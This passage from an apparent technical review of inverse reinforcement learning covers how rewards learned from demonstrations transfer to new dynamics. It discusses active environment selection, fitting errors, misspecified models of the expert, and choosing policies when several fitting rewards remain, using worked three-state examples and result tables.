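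Even at a large angle, the guarantee is too weak to use directly. For an expert with the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the temperature. With two actions, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and τ = 1, the product of these two factors is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large, and say the bounds cover the worst case and may be improvable. I think the useful part is the dependence on the angle, which a designer can use to choose between two candidate environments.

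The other bound covers a reward learned from one expert. In a target environment whose largest principal angle from the source is θ_max, the loss is at most

(2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max))

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. More data can shrink the first term in the brackets but not the second, which depends only on how far the target's dynamics are from the source's and on how extreme the candidate rewards are. This helps to explain the earlier example in which a 1% slip made a perfectly fitting reward fail. That reward had entries of around 100, when the true ones were at most 1. A learner that had ruled out such rewards in advance would have had a small D, and the bound would have protected it from so small a change.

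An experiment tested the theory in a grid with wind. The agent moved to the cell it intended, but with some probability the wind pushed it one cell further. One expert demonstrated in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. The experiment used four wind strengths between 1% and 100%, and between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. At 1%, the two experts acted under almost the same dynamics. The learned reward was then tested in a south wind, and in still air with the four actions cyclically reassigned. As the wind strengthened, the second principal angle grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one, and policies trained on it did better in both test environments.

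### Tasks designed for the learner

If the learner can design the environments, it can find the reward very quickly. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a learner that chooses a series of tasks, watches the expert in each and may add known bonuses to the expert's unknown reward. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1.

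In their construction, one state is a reference with zero reward, and the agent can never leave it. In every other state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other sends it to the reference state. An optimal expert stays in a state if the state's reward plus the learner's bonus is positive, and leaves if the sum is negative, so the learner can find the rewards by binary search. In the three-state example, with S as the reference and no bonuses, the expert stays in A and leaves B, so A's reward is between 0 and 1 and B's is between −1 and 0. Next, the learner adds a bonus of −0.5 in A. The expert still stays, so A's reward is at least 0.5. Each task halves the remaining range for every state at once, and seven tasks are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

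This does not require a soft-optimal expert. In a single task, an expert who always takes the best action does not show how much better it is than the alternatives, but the bonuses make it possible to measure that difference. However, the expert must still choose correctly as the search narrows and staying and leaving become almost equally good, which is when a human would be most likely to make a mistake. Also, few real tasks allow this much control over the dynamics.

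Amin and colleagues also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates only if the policy loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) containing the rewards that could still be true, and plans with the reward at its centre. Each correction rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. Even if an adversary picks the tasks, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is one less than the number of states.

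The learner can meet this guarantee without ever finding the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner needs at most one demonstration and can copy it from then on. A new kind of task may expose an error, but the number of serious errors is limited. For a system that people can supervise and correct, such a limit may be more useful than a precise estimate of the reward.

### Environment design

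Most learners can only choose among the environments available to them. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one where acting on current beliefs about the reward would lead to the largest loss. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and, for each candidate environment, finds the policy with the smallest average regret over that distribution. It then asks the expert to demonstrate in the environment whose policy has the highest average regret.

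Suppose that after watching the expert in the original three-state environment, the learner gives equal probability to the true reward and the fitted one. Both rewards make a the best choice in that environment, so the expected regret there is zero and another demonstration would be wasted. The same holds for the environment with the 1% fault. In the swapped environment, b is best under one reward and a under the other, and the wrong choice gives a regret of 9.47. Any policy therefore has an average regret of 4.74 there, so the learner sends the expert there.

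They illustrated the method with a maze that had three goal squares and some lava to avoid, in which the learner could place obstacles. In a fixed maze the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so its demonstrations never reveal the other two. The learner blocked the way to goals it had already found, and after two demonstrations in each of three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Three random mazes did not reveal all the goals.

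For larger tasks, they extended adversarial IRL to several environments, using one state-only reward for all of them and a separate shaping term for each. They replaced the probability distribution with a collection of rewards, each learned from a single environment. The learner could choose from 20 environments and received 50 demonstrations in total. The table gives average true returns in ten other environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

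| | Maze | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Adversarial IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Adversarial IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| GAIL, one environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. On Hopper and Half-Cheetah, choosing them at random did at least as well, and the differences were within the margin of error. Most of the improvement on those two tasks came from simply using more than one environment. Cloning doesn't always fail when the dynamics change. On Swimmer, it beat every learned reward because the expert's movements worked almost unchanged in the new environments.

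The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner must train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues found adversarial IRL itself to be unstable.

### Choosing by information gain

Villin and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer resources and has a guarantee. Their learner chooses from a finite set of known dynamics. The reward may depend on actions as well as states, but it must be a weighted sum of known features. The expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature.

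For each environment, the learner computes an information matrix, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a change in the reward along each direction. The measure is zero for directions that don't affect this behaviour, such as potential shaping under the environment's own dynamics. The learner adds up the matrices of the environments it has already used. To calculate the gain from another demonstration in an environment, it divides that environment's information along each direction by the total already collected along that direction, and takes the largest ratio.

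After ten demonstrations in the original three-state environment, an eleventh would add only a tenth to what the learner knows about x + 0.9y. A first demonstration in the swapped environment would add much more, because it would provide information in a direction where the learner has none.

Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is reasonably accurate, the loss that remaining ignorance can cause in an environment is at most proportional to the gain still available there. The environment where the expert has the most left to reveal therefore also has the weakest guarantee, and a demonstration there both provides that information and strengthens the guarantee.

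The full procedure has two phases:

1. Cycle through all the environments until the reward estimate is good enough to compute the gains reliably.
2. Send the expert to the environment with the largest estimated gain, fit the reward again to all the demonstrations, and repeat.

With n demonstrations, the worst loss across the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward the environments can together reveal, not on the number of environments. If 99 of 100 environments are near-duplicates, cycling through all 100 wastes almost all of the expert's time, while the active method soon stops selecting the duplicates.

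For a target outside the set, the bound has a second term that no number of demonstrations can reduce. This term covers directions of the reward that matter in the target but that no environment in the set can reveal. In the three-state example, a learner restricted to the original and swapped environments could choose between them perfectly and still know nothing about the level of S. It can learn that level only if the set also includes an environment where the agent can stay in S.

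When the expert is available only once, the learner can choose all the environments in advance. It computes the information matrices as if the reward were zero everywhere, which requires no demonstrations. The guarantee is looser but still does not depend on the number of environments.

### How much the choice helped

Villin and colleagues tested the method in the random environments described in the first section. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100. In a uniformly diverse set, all ten training environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in an arbitrarily diverse set some were similar to each other and others were unlike the rest.

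| | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase method | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation (Chae and colleagues) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
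| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, nearly all the benefit came from using several environments, and choosing among them actively lowered the loss by only 0.29 more than cycling through them did. This small difference makes sense because no environment was much more informative than the others, and the active method visited them about equally often.

The choice of environment mattered much more in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Cycling through all ten dynamics gave a loss of 19.59, barely better than the 20.01 from cloning a single expert. Active choice reduced the loss to 12.63, about a third less than cycling. It mostly chose dynamics from which rewards transferred well to most of the others, along with the most isolated one. Its worst loss was still more than four times as large as in the uniformly diverse sets, so choosing well did not make up for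 a poor set of candidates.

IRL in one environment did slightly worse than cloning in both kinds of set. A reward learned without enough variety in the dynamics is no safer than a cloned policy.

Choosing environments actively from the start also beat the two-phase method, although only the two-phase method has the guarantee. Villin and colleagues suggest that the first phase was longer than necessary, and that the active rule may begin on its own with environments that reveal something new.

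### Why an unsolvable maze can be informative

Villin and colleagues also tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 squares, where the agent could move or wait and three goal squares had different rewards. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked the way to every goal.

A maze in which the expert cannot reach any goal can still be informative, because the learner doesn't know at the start that the ordinary squares are worthless. If one of them carried a reward, a soft-optimal expert shut in with it would tend to go there and wait. When the expert wanders at random instead, the learner can conclude that all the squares within reach are worth the same, and can then attribute the expert's preferences in other mazes to the goals. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, say that unsolvable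 mazes provide no information, and their method tends to avoid them because every policy has low regret there.

A three-state environment in which both actions lead to A would work the same way. The expert's choice in S would not affect the next state, so it would depend only on x, and a 50–50 split would show that x = 0. Combined with the equation from the original environment, this gives y = 2.

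The argument relies heavily on the expert being soft-optimal. A person shut in a maze with no way out might give up, test the walls or stand still, and a learner that took standing still as evidence of a reward on that square would be wrong. I would be wary of using unsolvable tasks with human demonstrators until somebody has tested the approach.

The evidence for active selection is promising but comes from very small problems. In the experiments of Villin and colleagues, the learner could list every state, knew all the dynamics and computed optimal policies exactly, and simulated experts provided every demonstration. They leave larger problems to future work, for which they suggest learning the features with a neural network and applying the method to its last layer. Fitting the reward also requires computing an optimal policy for each of the dynamics used, which is quick with 49 squares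 but would take much more computation for a car. The four control tasks in the 2024 work are larger and closer to real applications, but careful selection beat random selection on only two of them.

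## Errors that come from fitting: few data, unstable training and a wrong model of the expert

A learned reward can be bad even when its form is suitable and the demonstrations come from informative environments. Errors can come from having too few demonstrations, from training the reward alongside a policy, as is usually done, and from wrong assumptions about how the expert turns preferences into actions.

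### States the expert never visited

A neural network trained on demonstrations also assigns rewards to states that the expert never visited, and those rewards depend largely on the training objective. Maximum-entropy IRL raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along those of other policies. A flexible network can do this by assigning a high reward along the demonstrated paths and a low, nearly flat reward everywhere else. An agent that starts away from those paths then gets no indication of which way to go.

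Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *BC-IRL* with a simulated point that has five steps to reach the centre of a plane. From four demonstrations, adversarial IRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the demonstrated paths and low elsewhere. Their own method, BC-IRL, learned a reward that rose towards the centre from every direction. Both rewards depended only on the state, so the difference came from the fitting.

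BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it trains, not by the likelihood of the demonstrations. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy, score the states it reaches with the current reward, and improve the policy by one step of reinforcement learning.
2. Measure how far the improved policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states.
3. Work out how a small change in the reward would have changed the improved policy, and adjust the reward so that the policy moves closer to the expert.

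With θ for the policy's parameters, ψ for the reward's and α for the step size, the quantities are

θ′ = θ + α × (policy gradient under the reward R_ψ)

loss(ψ) = average of (π_θ′(s) − a)² over the demonstrated states s and actions a

The loss is the behaviour cloning loss, but here it changes only the reward. The loss depends on ψ through θ′, and θ′ depends on the reward in every state the policy reached while exploring. The loss therefore trains the reward even in states the expert never visited. The policy update must be differentiable with respect to the reward, which rules out soft actor-critic and similar algorithms.

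In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to move its tip to a given point. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides. Szot and colleagues then used the learned rewards to train new policies for goals in larger cubes, and compared these policies with ones copied directly from the training phase. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column excludes the starts and goals used in training.

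| | 0.4 m cube | 0.55 m cube | 0.55 m cube, unseen region only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, BC-IRL reward | 100 | 76 | 78 |
| New policy, adversarial IRL reward | 94 | 34 | 34 |
| Copied BC-IRL policy | 70 | 48 | 49 |
| Copied adversarial IRL policy | 57 | 38 | 42 |
| GAIL | 58 | 37 | 42 |
| Behaviour cloning | 56 | 35 | 39 |

With the original goals, policies trained on the two rewards succeeded 100% and 96% of the time, so that test would have shown almost no difference between the rewards. In the largest cube, which has about 20 times the volume of the original, a new policy trained on the adversarial reward did no better than the old policy.

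Part of the problem is that policies learn slowly from the adversarial reward. In the point task, this reward peaked close to the goal, but policies trained on it from new starting points ended at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal, against 0.04 for BC-IRL. The 0.53 is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.78 over three runs. With three times as much training, the distance fell to 0.08.

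These experiments changed the starts and goals, not the dynamics, but they still matter for transfer because new dynamics also take a policy into new states. However, BC-IRL does not resolve the ambiguities that a change of dynamics exposes. In the three-state example, the true reward and the fitted one train the same policy in the source environment, so BC-IRL's loss is the same for both once training has converged. BC-IRL also cannot supply missing information. If a hazard lay in a region that no demonstration passed near, a reward rising smoothly towards the goal would lead an agent straight through it. Demonstrations from more varied starting points are the better remedy where the expert can provide them.

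### Rewards that suit only the policy they trained

Adversarial methods can also lose information during training. The best discriminator depends on how often the expert and the current policy visit each state. If neither visits a state, no training example constrains the reward there.

Suppose an agent learning to drive the hatchback keeps hitting the kerb. The discriminator easily tells this apart from the commuter's driving, so the reward near the kerb falls and the agent learns to stay away. Later training data contain no collisions. Each update still changes weights that the network uses for all states, so the reward near the kerb can drift back up without increasing the loss. This doesn't hurt the agent that has already learned to avoid the kerb, but a new agent in the van starts out driving badly and may no longer be penalised for hitting it.

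Fu and colleagues describe this as the reward forgetting the signal it gave to earlier policies, which they say makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. The symptom is a large gap between the policy trained alongside the reward and a new policy trained on the finished reward, so retraining in the source environment can reveal the problem before any transfer. Guided cost learning showed an extreme gap in the point task of Szot and colleagues. The policy trained alongside the reward reached the goal almost exactly, while a new policy trained on that reward, with the same distribution of starting points, ended at a squared distance of 2.07. Forgetting would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

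As a remedy, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. They say this helps somewhat but give no figures. If training runs much longer than 20 iterations, the window still drops the samples that show the earliest and crudest mistakes. A longer window also has a drawback, because the discriminator then compares the expert with an average of old policies, and the fitted reward is slightly off until all the policies in the window behave alike. Luo and colleagues keep the early penalties in another way, by averaging discriminators saved throughout training.

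### Source errors that carry over to the target

A learner with data from the target environment can estimate the reward first and then compute a target policy, or solve for both together. Hao and colleagues compare the two approaches when the learner has recorded data from both environments but cannot interact with either.

In the sequential approach, the learner fits a function to the source data, computes the reward from it, and treats that reward as correct from then on. The fitted function should satisfy a Bellman equation: its value in each state should equal an immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows. In practice it does so only approximately, and the difference between the two sides is the residual. The resulting error carries over into the reward, and the target policy is then optimized for it as if it were part of what the expert wanted.

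An example with a single state and a reward of 1 per step forever shows why solving the equations together helps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state's value is 10. If the learner's estimate is 9, the right side of the Bellman equation is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, so the residual is 0.1. Dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, which is exactly the amount that must be added to the estimate to correct it.

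The joint approach uses this information. Near the solution, its target equation behaves as if it had an extra term for the reward change implied by the source residual. When the source estimate is slightly too low, the computed reward falls and the extra term rises by the same amount, so the two cancel. The remaining effect is second-order, so halving the error reduces it to about a quarter. The term follows from solving the two sets of equations at once and doesn't have to be added by hand.

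The division in the example relied on knowing what happens after each step. If the learner's estimate of the source dynamics is wrong, so is the correction, and the error carries over to the target under either approach. Errors in the estimated target dynamics also remain.

Hao and colleagues tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The target environment differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, discount and temperature. They gave the learner 25,000 target episodes but only 2,500 source episodes, to imitate scarce expert data. The table gives averages over ten datasets with ten runs each, at the lowest target temperature. All errors are mean squared errors.

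| | Regret | Target Q-function error | Target state-value error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.171 | 5.41 | 83.4 | 5.63 |
| Joint | 0.168 | 3.17 | 6.7 | 4.76 |
| Sequential, then a joint correction | 0.168 | 3.26 | 6.4 | 18.62 |

The joint approach cut the error in the state values by 92%, but regret fell by less than 2%. The sequential method's estimates of the value of its policy's actions were far off, but the actions themselves were nearly right. In this test, the joint approach therefore offered little to someone who only needs a treatment policy, but it was much more useful for predicting how well the policy would perform.

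The last row of the table shows that a reward can support good decisions in one target and still be too inaccurate to reuse in another. The variant in that row starts from the sequential solution and learns a correction to it using both sets of equations. Its target values and regret were as good as the joint method's, but its reward error was more than three times the sequential method's. Its error for no treatment was about four times the joint method's, and because the learner computes each treatment's reward by comparing it with no treatment, that error shifts the reward of every treatment in the same state.

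The joint approach also loses some of the advantages of learning a reward in advance. It needs target data before it can finish learning the reward, must be solved again for each new target, and requires source data that cover the situations that matter in the target. Hao and colleagues say that it will not perform better in every finite sample, because it solves a larger problem. Both approaches assume that the source expert is exactly soft-optimal.

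### When the model of the expert is wrong

No human expert is exactly soft-optimal, so it matters which departures from that model cause errors in the recovered reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this question for several common models of the expert, assuming unlimited data.

Assuming the wrong temperature for the expert is the mildest mistake. In the three-state example, demonstrations from an expert with temperature 1 imply that x + 0.9y = 1.8, where x is how much more reward a gives than b, and y is how much more leaving A gives than leaving B. A learner that assumes a temperature of 2 infers 3.6 instead. All its inferred rewards are twice as large, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general, and that for a soft-optimal model a wrong temperature is the only kind of mistake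 that always preserves the ranking.

The size of the reward does matter if the learner combines it with something measured on a fixed scale. In the earlier example, where a carried a known effort penalty of 3 points, the learner solved −3 + 0.9y = −1.2 and correctly found y = 2. If the temperature is wrongly set to 2, the right side becomes −2.4 and y is 0.67. An agent trained with an entropy bonus would also act less randomly if its rewards were twice as large.

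A wrong discount can do more harm. Suppose the expert's discount is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.8. The learner then accepts any reward with x + 0.8y = 1.8, including x = 17.8 and y = −20. At the true discount, this reward makes a worth 17.8 − 18 = −0.2 relative to b, so an agent trained on it chooses b, even in the source environment. A smaller error in the discount can cause the same failure, but only with a more extreme reward, such as x = 179.8 and y = −200 when the learner assumes 0.89. A state-only learner, which has x = 0, would find y = 2.25 instead of 2 and still make the right choice.

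The learner can also be wrong about how the expert plans. Some IRL methods assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, who also picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ), but uses the ordinary Q-function for optimal behaviour, with no entropy bonuses. Suppose a driver can choose between a single parking space and a car park with ten identical spaces, and values the car park 1 more than the single space. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann-rational driver with temperature 1 picks the car park 73% of the time. A soft-optimal driver would also count the entropy bonus for choosing among ten spaces, which is log 10 = 2.3, and pick the car park 96% of the time. A learner that sees 73% and assumes a soft-optimal driver concludes that the car park's value relative to the single space is 1 − 2.3 = −1.3, so it wrongly infers that the driver prefers the single space.

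According to Skalse and Abate, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the most misspecification of the standard models of the expert. It gives a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification, and the soft-optimal model falls in between. These guarantees hold only for the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

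### How sensitive the reward is to small mistakes

A nearly correct discount or model of the dynamics need not give nearly the right ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that it would. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently two rewards rank policies, where 1 means opposite orders and most pairs are close to 0.5. It proves that if the learner's discount is wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, as long as actions have some effect on the next state. The same holds if the learner's model of the source dynamics is wrong by any amount and the reward may depend on the next state.

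A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy, such as those due to limited data. An expert that gets +0.01 for leaving A and −0.01 for leaving B chooses action a 50.45% of the time, compared with 49.55% if the signs are reversed. The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but a thousand observed choices could not reliably distinguish them. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same large potential shaping to both makes them large without changing either policy. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this problem, even if the learner considers only rewards of a fixed size.

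I read these theorems as limits on what can be guaranteed without further assumptions, since a single pair of rewards can disprove a guarantee. The failures in the discount example, like those under small changes in dynamics, needed very large rewards, which a learner can exclude. Skalse and Abate say restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. They also suggest using algorithms designed to tolerate misspecification, like that of Viano and colleagues, and combining demonstrations with other data.

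### Mistaken beliefs and biases

Restricting the reward does not help if the expert is systematically mistaken. Suppose the three-state expert wants to reach A but wrongly believes that a leads to B and b leads to A. It then chooses b 86% of the time. A learner that assumes the expert knows the dynamics concludes that leaving A is worth 2 less than leaving B, when it is actually worth 2 more. If the expert also confuses the actions in the swapped environment, its choices there fit the reversed reward perfectly. The learner then gets the wrong values of x and y from the same two environments that would identify them correctly for a competent expert.

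*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats behaviour as the result of a discount, a reward and the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and explains that an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot separate the three without further restrictions. Sometimes the reward is known, as when a player serving in a game earns 1 for winning it and 0 otherwise. The observer can then infer the player's beliefs, given reasonable assumptions about their form.

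In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise the problem to every kind of irrationality. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

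Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy π, because the planner can ignore the reward and output π. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore gives no information about the reward. This is a serious problem for an agent meant to serve the person, because whatever policy it follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

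The obvious answer is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and argue that this fails. For the commuter, all of these explanations fit the behaviour:

- The commuter cares about nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The commuter gets a point for doing exactly what they do in each state, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
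- The commuter loses a point for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The commuter wants the opposite of what a sensible observer would say, and plans in a way that reliably achieves the opposite of what they want.

If a program outputs a planner and reward that fit, a short addition that applies the planner to the reward makes it output the policy. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Each of the first three explanations takes only a few more instructions once the policy is available, so they are close to the simplest possible. The fourth negates both the reward and the planner's input. It is about as simple as the sensible explanation, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its negative.

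More data would not change this, since the argument already assumes perfect knowledge of the person's policy and environment. The argument does depend on a reasonable programming language, in which these operations are short. The further claim that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the first three is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of a person's biases contains a lot of detail, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour.

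One objection is that the argument proves too much. A physicist who divides the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions could equally well put everything into the laws, yet physicists seem to manage. Another is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might simulate how the person really plans and what they want, so a preference for simplicity could find the true structure after all. I find the second objection fairly persuasive for prediction, but somebody would still have to say which part of the program is the reward and which is the planner, and the program's length doesn't settle that. In a comment on a later post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes raised the same difficulty for a perfect model of the human brain, which might not help without a function that extracts preferences and biases from it.

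Another objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about which preferences and mistakes are reasonable, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. For example, assuming that experts usually do better than chance rules out the fourth explanation of the commuter. But it would also lead a learner to misread the three-state expert who has the actions confused, so even a weak assumption can be wrong about a particular person.

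Watching the expert on tasks where the reward is already known is a practical way to support such assumptions. If the confused expert is offered a point for reaching A and keeps choosing b in the original environment, the learner can infer that the expert's beliefs are wrong and allow for this when interpreting other demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and uses supervised learning to fit it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Learning the planner from known rewards requires the expert to make the same kinds of mistakes in the tasks with known rewards as in the other tasks. This is more plausible when the expert switches between two cars than when they move from a driving simulator to a busy road.

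## Choosing a policy when several rewards still fit

Sometimes a learner must choose a policy even though no more demonstrations are available and the rewards that fit the existing ones imply different behavior in the target environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the methods for doing this into best-case, worst-case and average-case approaches.

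All of them can be stated in terms of regret(π, r), the regret that a policy π would have in the target if a candidate reward r were the expert's. With F for the feasible set, the learner picks the policy π that minimises one of these quantities:

- Best case: the smallest regret(π, r) over all r in F
- Worst case: the largest regret(π, r) over all r in F
- Average case: the sum of w(r) × regret(π, r) over all r in F

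The weight w(r) is a prior, meaning how plausible the learner considered r before seeing any demonstrations.

Three rewards that fit the expert exactly are enough to show how the objectives differ in the three-state example. The last two columns give the regret of always choosing the same action in S after a and b swap effects.

| | a in S | b in S | Leaving A | Leaving B | Regret, always a | Regret, always b |
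|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 9.47 | 0 |
| Fitted reward | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.47 |
| Third reward | +1.35 | −1.35 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 18.95 |

The best-case objective can't separate the two actions, because each has zero regret under at least one reward. In practice, a best-case method, like most IRL methods, optimises whichever reward its algorithm happens to return. Its true regret here is 0 or 9.47, depending on which reward that is.

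A worst-case learner randomizes at S to limit its largest possible regret. If it chooses a with probability p on each visit to S, its regret is 9.47p under the true reward and 18.95(1 − p) under the third. It minimizes the larger of the two by setting p = 2/3, which makes both 6.32. Its regret would be no higher under any other reward in the table.

With equal weights, always choosing a has an average regret of 3.16, and always choosing b has an average regret of 9.47. The average-case learner therefore always chooses a, and its true regret is 9.47.

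These answers depend heavily on which rewards are in the table. Suppose we replace the third reward with one that gives −0.45 for a, +0.45 for b, +1.5 on leaving A and −1.5 on leaving B. The new reward fits the expert just as well, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either table. But now the worst-case learner chooses a only a third of the time, and the average-case learner always chooses b.

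### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

To avoid picking rewards by hand, one can give equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1. This is the most popular prior in the literature, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration.

In their example, an agent in the first of two states can stay there or move to the second state for good. The second state has two actions, and both keep the agent there. When the discount is close to 1, only three rewards matter: the one for staying in the first state and the two in the second. Under the uniform prior, each is equally likely to be the largest, so moving is optimal with probability 2/3. There are four deterministic policies, since each specifies an action in both states. The two that move are each optimal with probability 1/3, and the two that stay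 are each optimal with probability 1/6. Moving is more likely to be optimal only because the second state has two chances of a high reward.

Soft-optimal experts cause a similar problem. With one state, two actions and a temperature of 1, the log-odds of the expert's choice equal the difference between the two rewards. That difference can't exceed 2 if both rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the prior rules out an expert who chooses one action more than 88% of the time.

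Lazzati and Metelli keep the equal weights but change which rewards receive them. For a soft-optimal expert, they bound the soft values and advantages in the source environment instead of the rewards:

|V(s)| ≤ C₁ and |A(s,a)| ≤ C₂

In Cao and colleagues' formula, every reward that fits a policy π equals λ log π(a|s) plus terms in V. The bound on V is the same for every policy, so every policy has an equally large set of fitting rewards, as long as C₂ is large enough to allow for the policy's least likely action.

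This makes the prior neutral about what the expert will do in the source environment. But the learner uses the prior after the expert has acted, when only the relative weights of the rewards that fit the expert's policy matter. Neutrality between policies doesn't determine those weights, because any other distribution over V would be just as neutral if the learner used the same one for every policy. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that their prior for optimal experts can favour some policies over others in a new environment, where the learner has to choose one.

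### Planning with the average reward

Averaging regret over infinitely many rewards sounds expensive, but it only requires solving one planning problem. The highest possible return under each reward doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy collects them. Its average return over many rewards therefore equals its return under the average reward:

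sum of w(r) × J(π; r) = J(π; sum of w(r) × r)

Here J(π; r) is the return of π under r in the target, and the weights sum to 1. The learner can compute the average reward, called the centroid, and train one policy on it. The centroid of the three rewards in the table gives +0.75 for a, −0.75 for b, +0.17 on leaving A and −0.17 on leaving B. After the swap, a trip that starts with a has a return of 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.6 and one that starts with b has a return of −0.6, so the agent chooses a.

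Under Lazzati and Metelli's prior, the centroid has a simple formula. V and −V have equal weight, so the terms containing V average to zero. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, this leaves

centroid(s,a) = log π_E(a|s)

after rescaling. This is the log-policy reward on which unrestricted adversarial IRL converges, so in the three-state example an agent trained on it still chooses a after the swap. The expert's value for A is 2 higher than its value for B, but the prior gives equal weight to rewards under which it is 2 lower, so the centroid treats the two states as equally good.

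For a perfectly optimal expert, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions. In states the expert never visited, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. If the expert visits every state, this is the reward that only recorded the commuter's habits, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that its optimal policy under any dynamics is the expert's old policy.

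They know that Fu and colleagues warned against transferring the log-policy reward, but they defend it on the grounds that it minimises average error when the learner knows nothing else. The argument is correct for their prior, but designers usually know more. A designer who knew that the commuter cares about stopping before red lights and not about pedal positions could build this into the prior and get a much better centroid. The formula's main attraction is that the learner needs only the frequencies of the expert's actions, not the source dynamics.

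Their simulations used a grid of 100 squares. In the target, each of the four movement commands moved the agent in the opposite direction, so the command for left moved it right. Policies trained on the centroids resembled the policy whose occupancy measure in the target came closest to the expert's in the source. Both kinds of policy moved toward squares the expert had visited and repeated the expert's commands there. The occupancy-matching policy favored the squares where the expert had spent the most time, while the centroid policies treated all visited squares alike.

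Two other methods looked worse. The cloned policy often behaved meaninglessly in the target environment, and a policy trained on a reward chosen at random from those that fit had little in common with the expert's. But Lazzati and Metelli specified the expert's policies directly instead of deriving them from a reward, so the simulations measure how closely a policy resembles the expert's, not its regret. If the expert had wanted to reach a particular square, repeating the expert's commands with the controls reversed would have been a mistake.

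### Limiting the worst regret

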